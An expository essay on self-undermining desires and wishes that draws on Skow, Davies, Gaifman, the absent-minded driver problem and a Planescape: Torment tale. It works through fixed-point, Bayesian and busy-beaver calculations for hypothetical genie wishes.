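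This gets some support from the view that to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that one believes would bring it about. A desire, on this view, therefore sorts possible worlds into those the person wants and those he doesn't, and no consistent sorting corresponds to a desire for its own frustration. Skow (2009), in *Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire*, imagines a man who has paid a hypnotist to implant such a desire and sincerely believes that it worked. On this view, he is mistaken, because no one can have that desire.

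It is less plausible to deny that anyone can desire to be badly off. As Bradley points out, that desire is paradoxical only if the desire theory is true, and a hedonist finds nothing strange in it. Skow describes a philosophically trained man, full of self-loathing, who knows what welfare is and wants his own to be negative. It is hard to deny that he has this desire.

Skow adds a case in which a man wants to be badly off, with strength 10, while he eats peanuts, which he wants with strength 20. His welfare is 20 − 10 = 10, and there is no contradiction. But his appetite for peanuts fades as he eats. Once it drops below 10, this combination of desires becomes impossible, so he would have to stop wanting to be badly off at that moment, even though he would notice only that he was less keen on peanuts.

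The paradox can also arise between two people with ordinary desires. Suppose Ann's only desire is that Bob be well off, and Bob's only desire is that Ann be badly off. If Ann is well off, her desire is satisfied, so Bob is well off. Then his desire is satisfied, so Ann is badly off. But if Ann is badly off, Bob's desire is satisfied, so he is well off. Then her desire is satisfied, so she is well off. Anyone who solves the paradox by denying that the desires are possible has to say that a kind woman and a spiteful man cannot have these feelings about each other.

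### Satisfaction by degrees

Skow's own solution keeps the desire but changes the theory. Satisfaction now comes in degrees, from −1 for complete frustration to 1 for complete satisfaction, rather than being all or nothing. A desire then contributes its strength multiplied by its degree of satisfaction.

In Skow's example, a man's desires for things like cold beer, salty peanuts and warm weather contribute a total of −6. He also wants, with strength 10, to be badly off. If that desire is simply on or off, his welfare is either 10 − 6 = 4 or −10 − 6 = −16, and each refutes itself. Now suppose that welfare can be no higher than some number M and no lower than −M. The desire to be badly off is completely satisfied at −M and completely frustrated at M. The simplest rule for the levels in between is a straight line, so at welfare W the desire is satisfied to degree −W/M. The man's welfare must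 then meet the condition

W = −6 + 10 × (−W/M)

Collecting the terms in W gives W × (M + 10)/M = −6, and therefore

W = −6M/(M + 10)

At that level, the desire is satisfied to degree 6/(M + 10). If M is 20, his welfare is −120/30 = −4 and the degree of satisfaction is 6/30 = 0.2. These values are consistent, because −6 + 10 × 0.2 = −4. Wanting to be badly off has raised his welfare slightly, from −6 to −4, but he is still badly off.

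The straight line is only for convenience. The solution requires only that the degree of satisfaction change continuously, without jumps, as welfare changes. Any welfare level W would satisfy the desire to be badly off to some degree. Let N(W) be the total welfare that all the man's desires would then contribute. On the desire theory, his actual welfare must be a fixed point of N, a level at which N(W) = W.

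The desire contributes between −10 and 10, so N(W) always lies between −16 and 4. N(W) is therefore at least W when W = −16 and at most W when W = 4. If N(W) changes without jumps, it must equal W somewhere between those two levels, and it does so only once because N(W) never rises as W rises. With an on-or-off desire, N(W) is 4 when W is below zero and −16 otherwise, so it jumps from above W to below W at zero and never equals it.

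The change from satisfaction to frustration can be as abrupt as we like, as long as it is not instantaneous. Suppose it happens entirely between −b and b, again in a straight line. The same calculation applies, with b in place of M.

| b | Welfare | Degree of satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | −4 | 0.2 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | −0.286 | 0.571 |
| 0.01 | −0.006 | 0.599 |
| 0 (instant change) | no solution | no solution |

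As the band narrows, welfare approaches zero and the degree of satisfaction approaches 0.6. But in the limit the desire has a sharp cut-off, so it cannot be satisfied to degree 0.6.

Skow therefore has to say that nobody can have a sharp cut-off desire to be badly off. This is easier to accept than the claim that nobody can want to be badly off at all, but some people may insist that they have felt exactly this desire and that only a welfare level below zero would have satisfied them. Skow replies that they are confusing the satisfaction of a desire with a feeling of satisfaction. A desire can be satisfied without the person knowing it, so looking inward is a poor way to find out how fully a given outcome would satisfy it.

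It is still unclear what settles the matter. Someone who wants to run a marathon in three hours and takes 3:01 has presumably come close to getting what he wants, but the content of his desire does not determine how much credit he should get, or at what finishing time the credit would become a penalty. Skow offers no general rule, and doubts that every desire has degrees of satisfaction.

Degrees also help little with the case of a person whose only desire is to be well off. On the original theory, we can consistently suppose that the desire is satisfied and he is well off, or that it is frustrated and he is badly off, just as we can suppose that "This sentence is true" is true or that it is false. Degrees probably add the possibility that his welfare is exactly zero. Skow suggests that there may be no fact about how well off he is.

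A genie treating Achilles this way would have to grant his wish to degree 1/2, the only degree that equals one minus itself. A genie could half grant a wish for ten bottles of beer by providing five, but it is hard to imagine what half granting Achilles' wish would involve.

### Fewer than ten

Some philosophers base welfare on what people judge to be good for them rather than on what they desire, and require these judgements to be coherent. This requirement excludes Epimenides' judgement, since it is incoherent to judge that something is good for you because it is bad for you. However, Davies (2023), in *A new paradox for well-being subjectivism*, constructs a case that the requirement does not exclude.

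Pythagoras dislikes the number ten. He has made many judgements about what would be good for him, and by the end of his life exactly nine of them are satisfied, not counting the last. That last judgement, which Davies calls "Ten", is that it would be good for him if fewer than ten of his judgements were satisfied. If Ten is satisfied, the total is ten, so Ten is not satisfied. If Ten is not satisfied, the total is nine, so Ten is satisfied.

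With a different number of other satisfied judgements, the problem disappears.

| Other judgements satisfied | Number if Ten is satisfied | Number if Ten is not satisfied | Consistent answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9 | 8 | satisfied |
| 9 | 10 | 9 | none |
| 10 | 11 | 10 | not satisfied |

Davies stipulates that everything else in Pythagoras's life balances out to zero. Whether his life was good or bad for him therefore depends entirely on Ten, so we cannot use the theory to determine which it was. The same problem arises for desires, preferences and goals.

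The wording of Ten does not show whether it is paradoxical. It means the same for Pythagoras as for a man with eight satisfied judgements, who can hold it and have it satisfied. Nixon's and Jones's remarks about each other are likewise paradoxical or harmless depending on what else the two men said. A genie who inspected wishes one at a time could not sort the safe ones from the dangerous ones, because he would have to know how many of the person's other wishes had come true.

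A defender of the coherence requirement might say that Ten is incoherent because it conflicts with itself when nine other judgements are satisfied. Davies compares two kinds of conflict. One person thinks it good to eat food from Julia Child's recipes and bad to eat French food. The recipes are French, so she must be wrong about one or the other. Another person would like two different cakes but can afford only one. Her judgements are not mistaken, since with more money she could have satisfied both. Davies thinks Pythagoras is like the second person. He has not misunderstood what he values, and Ten would not have conflicted with itself if one of his other judgements had gone unsatisfied.

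Davies objects to discarding a judgement whenever circumstances prevent it from being satisfied along with the others. Someone who wanted to be both a chef and an accountant, and became a chef, would then lose nothing by giving up accountancy, because that ambition would no longer count. Davies finds this implausible, since hard choices are hard partly because of what we give up. Davies also sees no reason, apart from avoiding paradox, to discard every judgement that might become paradoxical in some circumstances. That would exclude Ten even for the man with eight, for whom it isn't paradoxical.

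More reflection would not necessarily help Pythagoras either. *A new paradox for well-being subjectivism* allows that his aversion to ten may have begun as a superstition about bad luck. But he now wants to avoid the number for its own sake, so learning that it is harmless would not change his mind.

Skow's degrees of satisfaction are awkward to apply here. Suppose Ten could be satisfied to degree 0.5 and add only 0.5 to the count. The count would be 9.5, which is fewer than ten in the ordinary sense, so Ten would be completely satisfied and the count would be ten. To find a fixed point, we would have to treat 9.5 as only partly fewer than ten.

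Hedonists can say how well Pythagoras's life went without mentioning Ten, but they know no better than anyone else whether Ten is satisfied.

If Pythagoras asks a genie to *grant* fewer than ten of his wishes, the genie can grant nine others and refuse this one. The wish then comes true, but the number of granted wishes stays at nine. If he asks instead that fewer than ten of his wishes *come true*, refusing doesn't help, because nine others have come true and this one would make ten. The genie's best course might be to bring him some beer he wished for earlier. Ten other wishes would then have come true, and the wish for fewer than ten would simply fail.

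### Reasons that refer to the choice

Desires and judgements can undermine themselves without anyone making a decision. In *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, Gaifman (1999) examines decisions that undermine the reasons for making them. In one of his puzzles, Mr. Z. shows Adam two boxes, each containing $10. Adam can take the left box or both. Mr. Z. then tells him that he will receive a $100 bonus if he acts irrationally, which means choosing an option while believing that another would be better for him. Adam knows that Mr. Z. is honest and reasons perfectly.

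Without the bonus, Adam should take both boxes. Taking only the left one therefore looks irrational, and would bring him $10 + $100 = $110. But if he takes only that box because he expects $110, he is acting rationally, so he gets no bonus and only $10. Adam then wonders whether taking both boxes is now the irrational choice, worth $20 + $100 = $120. If he takes both because he expects $120, that is rational too, and he gets only $20.

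Adam might then give up on the bonus and take both boxes because $20 is more than $10. But if that is the only rational choice, taking the left box is irrational and would have earned him $110. Tossing a coin does not help. If tossing one is a rational way to choose, he loses the bonus and would have done better to take both boxes for certain.

Gaifman's solution is a principle of acyclicity, under which a person's reasons for choosing an option may refer to that option and its alternatives but not, in any way that matters to the reasoning, to the person's own choosing among them. The one exception is a choice that sends a signal to someone else. For example, a man may meet a friend at the airport, though she needs no help, just so that she will know he chose to come.

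Adam's reason for taking both boxes is that $20 is more than $10, and this reason refers only to the options. The argument against taking both is that doing so for this reason would be rational and would lose him a bonus he could have had. The principle excludes that argument because it refers to his own choosing, so Adam takes both boxes and stops thinking about the bonus.

Mr. Z.'s offer is meaningful. If Adam took the left box on a whim, believing that he would have done better with both, he would get the $100, probably to his surprise. But he cannot use the offer as a reason for his choice. Achilles's genie is in the same position. If he refuses the wish because he is tired of Achilles, the wish will come true. But his reason for refusing cannot be that refusing would grant the wish, because that reason refers to his own choice to refuse.

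Gaifman defends the principle as more than a way to block paradoxes. He argues that people can choose what to do, but not what their reasons for doing it will be. If Mr. Z. offers Adam $100 to open a window, Adam can open it. If the offer is for *choosing* to open the window, Adam can still open it and act as if he intends to, but he cannot try to form the intention simply in order to have it.

The principle also applies where there is no contradiction. Suppose Mr. Z. offers the $100 for acting *rationally*. Adam takes both boxes and receives $120. But the bonus gives him no reason to spend more on opening a box than it contains. If opening the second box, which holds $10, cost him $11, paying would be irrational and would lose him the bonus. He should leave it closed and collect $110.

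### What acyclicity rules out

People who accept the principle are not allowed to use predictions of their own choice as evidence while making that choice. In Gaifman's example, Eve's friend Clive wants to borrow $1,000 and promises to pay back $1,500. Eve would normally lend him the money, but Cassandra warns her that Clive will not pay it back, and adds that Eve will lend it anyway. Eve follows the advice of anyone who has been right at least 80% of the time, and Cassandra has been right seven times out of eight.

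If Eve refuses the loan, Cassandra's prediction is wrong and her record becomes seven out of nine, or 78%, so Eve should not have trusted her and should have made the loan. If Eve makes the loan, the record becomes eight out of nine, or 89%, so she should have trusted Cassandra and refused. Under Gaifman's principle, Eve cannot use the result of her choice in making it, though the result can be added to Cassandra's record afterwards. She therefore goes by the existing record of seven out of eight and refuses the loan.

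The same rule also blocks a well-known argument for cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. In Gaifman's version, they get 10 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 11 and the other gets nothing. Whatever the other player does, each gains 1 by defecting. Hofstadter argued that two rational players would nevertheless cooperate, because they face the same problem and so will reach the same answer, and 10 each is better than 1 each.

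Gaifman objects that each player's reason for cooperating refers to his own choice, since it starts from "if I choose to cooperate" and draws a conclusion about the other player. The argument also undermines itself, because if it convinces the other player to cooperate, the first would do better to defect and take 11. Gaifman allows that other kinds of facts could connect the two players' actions, but thinks this would take very strong evidence, because even identical coins do not land the same way up just because they are identical. So two rational players who care only about these payoffs end up with 1 each, and the principle rules out the argument that might have brought them 10.

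The principle is hardest to apply in Newcomb's problem. Eve can take only a closed box, or take both it and an open box containing $1,000. A being who is very good at predicting people has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that she would take only that one, and nothing if it predicted that she would take both. In the many games Eve has seen, people who took only the closed box usually got $1,000,000, and people who took both usually got just $1,000.

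Acyclicity implies that Eve may not treat her choice as evidence about anything she thinks it does not affect. The money is either already in the closed box or not, so it seems that her choice cannot affect this. If so, she should ignore the record of past games and take both boxes, which gives her $1,000 more whatever the closed box contains. She would then probably leave with only the $1,000, like most people who reasoned this way before her.

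Gaifman would take one box. To do this without violating his own principle, he has to say that Eve's choice affects what is in the box, even though the being filled it before she chose and nobody can explain how the influence works. Eve has to decide what her choice affects before she can apply the principle, and in Newcomb's problem that is most of what people disagree about. Gaifman expected that if the game were real, he and many people he knew would soon switch to taking one box, and he suspected that David Lewis, the best-known philosopher on the other side, would switch too.

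## The last wish of a man who cannot remember the first two

Many of the folk tales that Ashliman collected end with a wish that puts everything back as it was. The wishers are no richer, but they remember what happened and would presumably choose differently next time. In a story from the computer role-playing game *Planescape: Torment* (1999), the wisher forgets what happened. A talking skull named Morte tells the story to Yves, a collector of tales, and Ur_Vile_Wedge's forum thread *Yves-Tale Chaser* includes a transcript.

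An old man sitting on a dark path has forgotten where he was going and who he is. A hag appears and asks for his third wish, which baffles him, since he remembers no first or second. She explains that his second wish was to return everything to the way it was before his first, and adds, "That's why you remember nothing." The man doesn't believe her but sees no harm in wishing, so he wishes to know who he is. "Funny," she says as she grants the wish and disappears forever. "That was your first wish."

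The game's hero has a similar problem. He wakes on a mortuary slab with no idea who he is and sets out to find out. He has lived hundreds of lives, some of them evil, according to *Planescape: Torment, Part 2* (2026), a history of the game. Tribality's *Performance Check* (2017) interprets the wishes as part of his own past, in which he learned who he was and suffered so much that he immediately wished to forget. Other players think Morte makes the story up to discourage him from searching. Morte's version never explains what went wrong with the first wish, so the old man knows only what the hag tells him.

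### Choosing twice with the same information

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, group the situations in which a person has to act into information sets, each containing situations the person cannot tell apart. A strategy assigns one action to each set, so it assigns the same action to situations that look the same. If the old man's third wish had looked exactly like his first, any fixed rule for choosing would have given the same wish both times.

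Piccione and Rubinstein call a person absentminded if he cannot tell an earlier decision from a later one on the same path. Their example is a driver who has to leave the highway at the second exit to get home, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and driving past both leads to a motel, worth 1. He cannot tell which intersection he is at. If he plans to exit, he will do so at the first one and get 0, so his best fixed plan is to keep driving and get 1. But he does better by leaving it to chance. If he drives on with probability p at each intersection, his expected payoff is

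4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

A driver who plans to keep driving whatever happens may be tempted to abandon his plan on the road. When he reaches an intersection, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second, so exiting seems to be worth (0 + 4)/2 = 2, which is more than the motel. But if he acts on this reasoning, he will exit at the first intersection and get 0. Piccione and Rubinstein consider this a paradox. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that there is no inconsistency. In their approach, the driver at an intersection controls only what he does there and must take his behaviour at the other one as given.

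The plan with p = 2/3 passes this test. The driver reaches the second intersection two-thirds as often as the first, so he should assign probability 0.6 to being at the first. Exiting is then worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Driving on is worth 2 on average if he is at the first intersection and 1 if he is at the second, so its expected value is also 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, and he gains nothing by changing his mind.

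An absentminded wisher can use chance in the same way. Suppose he has three wishes and two equally promising requests, A and B, exactly one of which would turn out well. If his first request turns out badly, he uses his second wish to undo it and erase his memory of it, then tries again with his third. If he always asks for A, he succeeds half the time, because he follows a failed A with another A. If he tosses a coin each time, he succeeds with probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4. If he could remember the first attempt, he would switch and be certain to succeed. Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024) find in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* that, in general, there is no upper limit to how much a player can gain from perfect memory.

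### What the hag gives away

The old man does not need to flip a coin, because he now has one wish instead of three and the hag has told him about the other two. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) distinguishes forgetting the outcome of a decision from forgetting whether one has made a decision at all. The man does not know he has ever made a wish until the hag speaks, and afterwards he knows he has made two and has forgotten only what the first one was.

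Piccione and Rubinstein's model excludes notes and other external memory aids, but the number of wishes left can serve as one. The man can decide to ask for A when he has three wishes left and B when he has one, which works as well as remembering. With five wishes, he could try a list of three requests in order, since each failed request uses one wish and undoing it uses another. He would forget the list and have to draw it up again each time, but he can expect it to be the same if he reasons in the same way from the same information.

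He can also work out what he probably wished for first. The hag says that everything is as it was before he made any wishes. Since he does not know who he is now, he did not know then either, and would naturally have asked. The wish he now feels inclined to make is further evidence. Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* notes that the driver's two decisions are correlated purely because of his imperfect memory, and the old man's first and third wishes are probably correlated for the same reason. He can use this correlation without breaking Gaifman's rule against treating one's own choice as evidence, as long as he reasons from his inclination before he chooses. He then has to ask why he used his second wish to cancel the first, when he could have wished for anything else.

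The man's second wish only restored an earlier state, so he must have had amnesia in that state too. The hag's explanation, "That's why you remember nothing," is easy to misread as saying that the second wish caused his amnesia. If it had, his first wish might have been for anything, and asking who he is would be a sensible way to recover what he had lost.

He goes ahead because he doesn't believe the hag and thinks a wish can do no harm. But his choice matters only if she can grant wishes, and in that case she is much more likely to be telling the truth about the first two. So he should choose as if he believed her, however much he doubts her. This reasoning fails if she can grant wishes but lies about the past, perhaps to scare him away from a good wish.

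The old man could have used his second wish to ask the hag to put everything back and leave him a note telling him not to ask who he was. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, imagine a pill that erases chosen memories and can leave a reminder that it has done so. Such a pill could help people sell information. A buyer wants to inspect the information before paying, but once he has seen it he has no reason to pay. With the pill, he can inspect it and then forget it if he decides not to buy, while still knowing that he turned it down. The old man learned who he was and chose to forget it, but he had no reminder of that choice.

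### "You have one wish left"

One reader of the tale proposed a version in which a genie appears and says only, "You have one wish left." You remember no earlier wishes, and nothing around you looks like the result of one. Another reader thought you would be an idiot to then make the wish you would have made first. The puzzle is how much the genie's remark should lower your trust in that wish.

The numbers here are purely illustrative. Suppose you start out 90% confident that your natural first wish would turn out well. If it would, there is a 2% chance that a genie who grants several wishes leaves you with one wish and no memory, perhaps because you undid the first for some trivial reason. If it would turn out badly, the chance is 50%, since you would often undo it and might not think to keep your memory. By Bayes's theorem, the probability that the wish would turn out well is now

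(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.018 / 0.068 ≈ 0.26

So your confidence falls from 90% to 26%. However, a genie who grants only one wish might use the same words, and you would learn nothing about your natural wish from meeting him. The table shows how your confidence depends on your prior probability that he was a one-wish genie. It also gives the expected value of making the wish, counting a good result as 10, a bad one as −20 and no change as 0.

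| Initial chance of a one-wish genie | Confidence in the natural wish | Expected value of making it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 26% | −12.1 |
| 10% | 66% | −0.2 |
| 50% | 86% | 5.8 |
| 100% | 90% | 7.0 |

Even a 10% chance that the genie grants only one wish restores much of your confidence, because a one-wish genie always puts you in this position and the other kind rarely does. This doesn't help the old man if he believes the hag, because she tells him he has already made two wishes.

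These figures also assume that any fault lay in the wish. If the genie had twisted a good wish, your second choice would be no safer than your first.

### Asking what went wrong

Readers suggested several uses for the last wish, including asking for whatever one would wish for after infinitely many tries. One reader suggested "I wish to know what went wrong with my first wish," to learn what to avoid in future. The man would have no wishes left, so this knowledge would be of little use unless he expected to meet another genie. The same reader's alternative was a magical map showing where to find every trapped genie, which would lead him to others where he could use such advice.

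The old man might harm himself by asking. If the trouble was that he learned who he was, a full answer would tell him again. If nothing went wrong, and he undid the first wish by mistake, the hag would have nothing to explain. He would do better to ask her an ordinary question, as Achilles did when he wanted to know what a meta-wish was. "What did I wish for first?" would not use up a wish, and the hag seems willing to answer it, since she tells him a moment later.

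### A wish for no effect

A more cautious suggestion was "I wish for this wish to have no further effect beyond this utterance." The wish refers to itself, but that is not the difficulty. An effect is a difference between what happens and what would have happened otherwise, so the genie needs a baseline, a default course of events to compare with. There are several candidates:

- **The world as it is now.** The genie would have to stop anything from changing.
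- **The world in which the wisher said nothing.** Speaking takes a few seconds, and the wisher might miss a passing cart as a result. The genie would have to cancel that consequence, unless "beyond this utterance" exempts whatever follows from the utterance. But then it also exempts whatever the genie does on hearing it.
- **The world in which the genie never appeared.** The genie would have to erase the wisher's memory of their meeting, which would put the old man back on the path, no wiser than before.

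It is also unclear whether the wish uses itself up. In the tale, the hag disappears once she has granted the last wish. If her disappearance counts as an effect, she has to stay, and the man still has a wish left.

A well-disposed genie might choose a sensible baseline for "no effect" without being told, but a malicious one could exploit the phrase's vagueness. As one reader pointed out, a well-disposed genie could probably also safely grant a more useful wish, such as one for money with no other effects.

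Even if the genie does understand and the wish changes nothing, one reader replied, the wisher and everyone they love will still die over about seventy years, and humanity will eventually go extinct. A defender of the wish could say that this is better than an immediate catastrophe and leaves seventy years to solve the problem some other way. But someone who thinks humanity has a 90% chance of dying out within a couple of centuries accepts that risk by wishing for nothing. The table scores the status quo as 0, which may be too generous. If it were worth −15, even the natural wish in the top row, at −12.1, would be better than no wish.

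The old man's second wish gives him some evidence about what leaving things alone is worth to him. When he made it, he had lived both with and without knowing who he was, and he chose to go back to not knowing. But he still had one wish left, and may have hoped to make better use of it.

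## The wish one would make after infinitely many tries

The old man on the path had two tries and remembered neither. In 2012, a reader of his story proposed a last wish that would let the wisher learn from as many tries as he liked. The genie works out what the wisher would ask for if he had n wishes in a row, and grants the nth wish "in the limit as n went to infinity". Before each wish, the wisher believes that it is the only one he will get and that the genie will reverse all the earlier ones. If that limit does not exist, the genie uses a particular finite n, the "busy beaver function of Graham's number", which is too large for anyone to write out.

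The proposal is attractive because the wisher's mistakes are only hypothetical, but it doesn't specify what he remembers. If he forgets every try, he is in the same position each time and presumably makes the same wish, so the limit is the wish he would have made anyway. If he remembers them all, he will find it hard to believe after a thousand reversals that the next wish is the only one that counts. The proposal seems to need a wisher who remembers how his earlier wishes turned out but is still convinced each time that there will be no others, and the genie would probably have to tamper with his mind to achieve this.

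Even this wisher may get stuck on his first hypothetical try. If the limit-based wish is the best use of a single wish, he will make it on that try and every later one. The sequence then has a limit, which is the limit-based wish itself, so the finite n is never used. The genie has to give him whatever that wish would give him, and any outcome is consistent with this, just as "This sentence is true" can consistently be true or false. The proposer later admitted that the wish needs a safeguard against infinite recursion. The genie could allow only plain wishes in the hypothetical tries, as Hofstadter's genie does in real ones.

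### What a limit of wishes could be

Call the hypothetical wishes w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on. The terms of a sequence get and stay close to its limit, but it is not obvious what makes two wishes close. Under the simplest definition, which doesn't require a notion of closeness, the sequence has a limit if the wisher always asks for the same thing from some try onwards, as in "a kingdom, a horse, a farm, a farm, a farm, …".

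A more general definition needs a distance d(v, w) between any two wishes v and w. The wish L is then the limit if, for every tolerance ε > 0, there is a try after which d(wₙ, L) is always less than ε. The answer can depend on the distance we choose:

- **Wording.** "A horse" and "a house" are one letter apart, though the wisher may care a great deal which he gets.
- **Value to the wisher.** If he likes a farm and a vineyard equally, the distance between them is zero. A sequence that alternates between them for ever has both as limits, and the genie has no basis for choosing.
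- **Outcome.** Suppose that on try n he asks for a chest of gold, with a share of 1/n for his brother. In the limit the brother gets nothing, although the wisher left him something on every try.

The choice of distance matters less if wishes have a maximum length, because there are then only finitely many. With 26 letters and a space, for example, there are 27¹⁰⁰ strings of 100 characters, or about 10¹⁴³. Different wishes cannot get arbitrarily close together, so any distance that keeps them apart gives the same result as the simplest definition. Since the wisher cannot keep finding new wishes, he either eventually sticks to one or keeps returning to at least two.

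### The fallback number

The busy beaver function comes from the theory of computation. A Turing machine is an idealized computer that moves along an endless tape, reading and writing symbols according to a finite table of rules. The size of the table depends on how many internal states the machine has, and there are only finitely many machines with n states and the two symbols 0 and 1. When started on a tape of 0s, some of these machines run forever and the rest eventually halt. In *The Busy Beaver Frontier*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson defines BB(n) as the largest number of steps taken by any of the machines that halt. For example, BB(2) = 6.

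No algorithm can compute BB(n) for every n. If one could, we could decide whether any n-state machine halts by running it for BB(n) steps and checking whether it had stopped. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide this for all machines. We can still find individual values, but it is hard work. To show that BB(5) is 47,176,870, Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, had to determine whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts. BB(6) is unknown. In August 2026, 1,094 six-state machines were still undecided, according to Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues (2026), in *At the Limits of Computability*.

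Graham's number, G, is an upper bound that the mathematician Ronald Graham gave for a problem about colouring the lines between the corners of a many-dimensional cube. Its definition uses arrows for repeated operations:

- 3↑3 = 3³ = 27
- 3↑↑3 = 3^(3³) = 7,625,597,484,987
- 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes, each the exponent of the one below.

The wish concerns Turing machines with G states, where G is Graham's number. To define G, let g₁ be 3↑↑↑↑3, let g₂ be two threes with g₁ arrows between them, let g₃ have g₂ arrows, and so on. G is g₆₄, and its digits would not fit in the observable universe. A machine with very few states can run for more than G steps before halting. bbchallenge's *Graham's number* lists the record-holders, from a 91-state machine in 2010 to a 14-state machine in 2024.

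BB(G) is nevertheless a definite whole number. A genie who knows every truth could use it. A genie who had to work it out could run all the G-state machines side by side, but he would never know whether the ones still running would eventually stop. He couldn't find the value by searching for a proof in standard set theory either. Aaronson reports that the theory, if consistent, cannot prove the value of even BB(748).

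Before he turns to the fallback, the genie also has to know that the limit does not exist. A million wishes for a farm do not guarantee another. Even a complete rule for the sequence might not be enough, as one of the undecided six-state machines shows. Dos Santos and colleagues reduce the behaviour of this machine, Antihydra, to two numbers, a and b, which start at 0 and 4. When b is even, a goes up by 2. When b is odd, a goes down by 1, unless it is already 0, in which case the machine halts. Each time, b grows by about half. The first few pairs are

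(0, 4), (2, 8), (4, 14), (6, 23), (5, 36), …

If odd and even values of b are equally common, a rises by 1/2 per step on average, so it will probably never run out. Nobody has proved this, and a person's wishes are unlikely to follow a simpler rule.

### Going round in a circle

In Terry Pratchett's *A Hat Full of Sky*, the witch Granny Weatherwax holds that in any story worth telling, the third wish undoes the harm of the first two. One reader thought the genie might find the same pattern here. Suppose the wisher's first two tries turn out badly, and on the third he wishes he had never met the genie. That wish erases his memory of the first two, so his fourth try is the same as his first, and the sequence repeats every three tries.

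People can also keep cycling through the same wishes without losing their memories. One participant in the discussion would rather give to the most effective charity than to his favourite causes, and would rather give to his favourite causes than spend the money on himself. But he would also rather spend it on himself than give it to the most effective charity. If he always asks for whatever he prefers to his last result, he will cycle through the three for ever. He suspected that anyone with such preferences has misjudged options that are hard to compare. If so, trying them all might eventually correct his preferences.

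If the cycle continues, there is no limit and the genie uses BB(G). What the wisher gets depends only on the remainder when BB(G) is divided by three. In Granny Weatherwax's cycle, a remainder of 1 gives him his first wish, 2 gives him his second, and 0 means he never met the genie.

The remainder depends in turn on which busy beaver function he meant, because the two functions called BB(n) often leave different remainders. Blanchard and colleagues avoid that notation because it originally stood for the largest number of 1s that a halting machine leaves on its tape, and later for the largest number of steps such a machine takes.

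| States | Most steps | Remainder | Most 1s | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 21 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 107 | 2 | 13 | 1 |
| 5 | 47,176,870 | 1 | 4,098 | 0 |

If the wisher had chosen five states instead of G, counting steps would give him his first wish, and counting 1s would mean that he never met the genie. For G states, nobody knows either remainder. Aaronson discusses a similar question from his former student Andy Drucker, who asked whether any algorithm can tell, for every n, if BB(n) is odd. The question is still open, and the answer may depend on the kind of machine. Aaronson points out that one can easily design an equally powerful programming language in which every program runs for an even number of steps. One could just as easily make the number of steps a multiple of three, and then the wisher would never have met the genie.

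In a cycle, the wisher is no wiser on try 3,000,000 than on try 3. Choosing an enormous number therefore doesn't improve the wish, though perhaps the proposer hoped that so much experience would make it nearly as good as a limit.

### A wish that ends the sequence

Another reader predicted that the genie would end up killing the wisher. The reader argued that the wisher might wish for death if his situation were bad enough, and that this is unlikely on any particular try but bound to happen over infinitely many. Since he could make no more wishes after that, death would be an absorbing state, one that a process can enter but never leave.

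This assumes that death would not be reversed like everything else. If the genie really undoes each wish before asking for the next, the wisher comes back to life and continues. But the proposal can also be read as requiring only that he *believe* the genie will reverse his wishes, in which case death could be final. The genie might then treat death as the wisher's permanent answer and grant it, or he might decide that both the limit and the fallback are undefined because there is no nth wish for any large n.

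The proposer of the wish replied that death is not inevitable, because the risk might shrink fast enough from one try to the next. Let rₖ be the probability that the wisher asks for death on try k, given that he has got that far. If the first try is safe, he survives n tries with probability

(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃)(1 − r₄) … (1 − rₙ)

Suppose the risk on try k is 1/k². Each factor is 1 − 1/k² = (k − 1)(k + 1)/k², so the product is

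(1 × 3)/(2 × 2) × (2 × 4)/(3 × 3) × (3 × 5)/(4 × 4) × … × (n − 1)(n + 1)/(n × n)

Almost everything cancels, which leaves (n + 1)/(2n). This approaches 1/2 as n grows, so he has an even chance of surviving for ever. If the risk is 1/k instead, the product is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × (n − 1)/n = 1/n

which approaches zero. The table compares these with a constant risk of one in a thousand.

| Tries | Risk 1/k² | Risk 1/k | Risk 1/1,000 |
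|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.991 |
| 100 | 0.505 | 0.01 | 0.906 |
| 1,000 | 0.5005 | 0.001 | 0.368 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.5000005 | 0.000001 | about 10⁻⁴³⁴ |
| no end | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

In general, if each risk of death is less than 1, the wisher has some chance of surviving for ever if and only if the risks add up to a finite total. The sum 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … is about 0.645, while 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without bound. So the proposer was right that death need not be inevitable, but the risk has to fall towards zero fast enough for the total to be finite.

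One reply was that there is no particular reason to expect that. If the wisher never changes, the risk is the same on every try, so he is certain to die eventually unless it is exactly zero. He might learn from his tries what makes life unbearable and avoid it. One suggestion was that he could wish to be incapable of wanting to die, but the protection does not last if the genie reverses that wish along with the others. Only what he remembers can make him safer. Stopping at BB(G) doesn't help much either, because if the risk on the kth try is 1/k from the second try on, his chance of getting that far is 1/BB(G).

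The same mathematics applies to anything that has to last for ever. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, point out that an individual with a constant risk of disappearing is certain to disappear eventually. They show that it can have some chance of surviving for ever if it keeps making copies of itself, and that the number of copies need only grow logarithmically with time.

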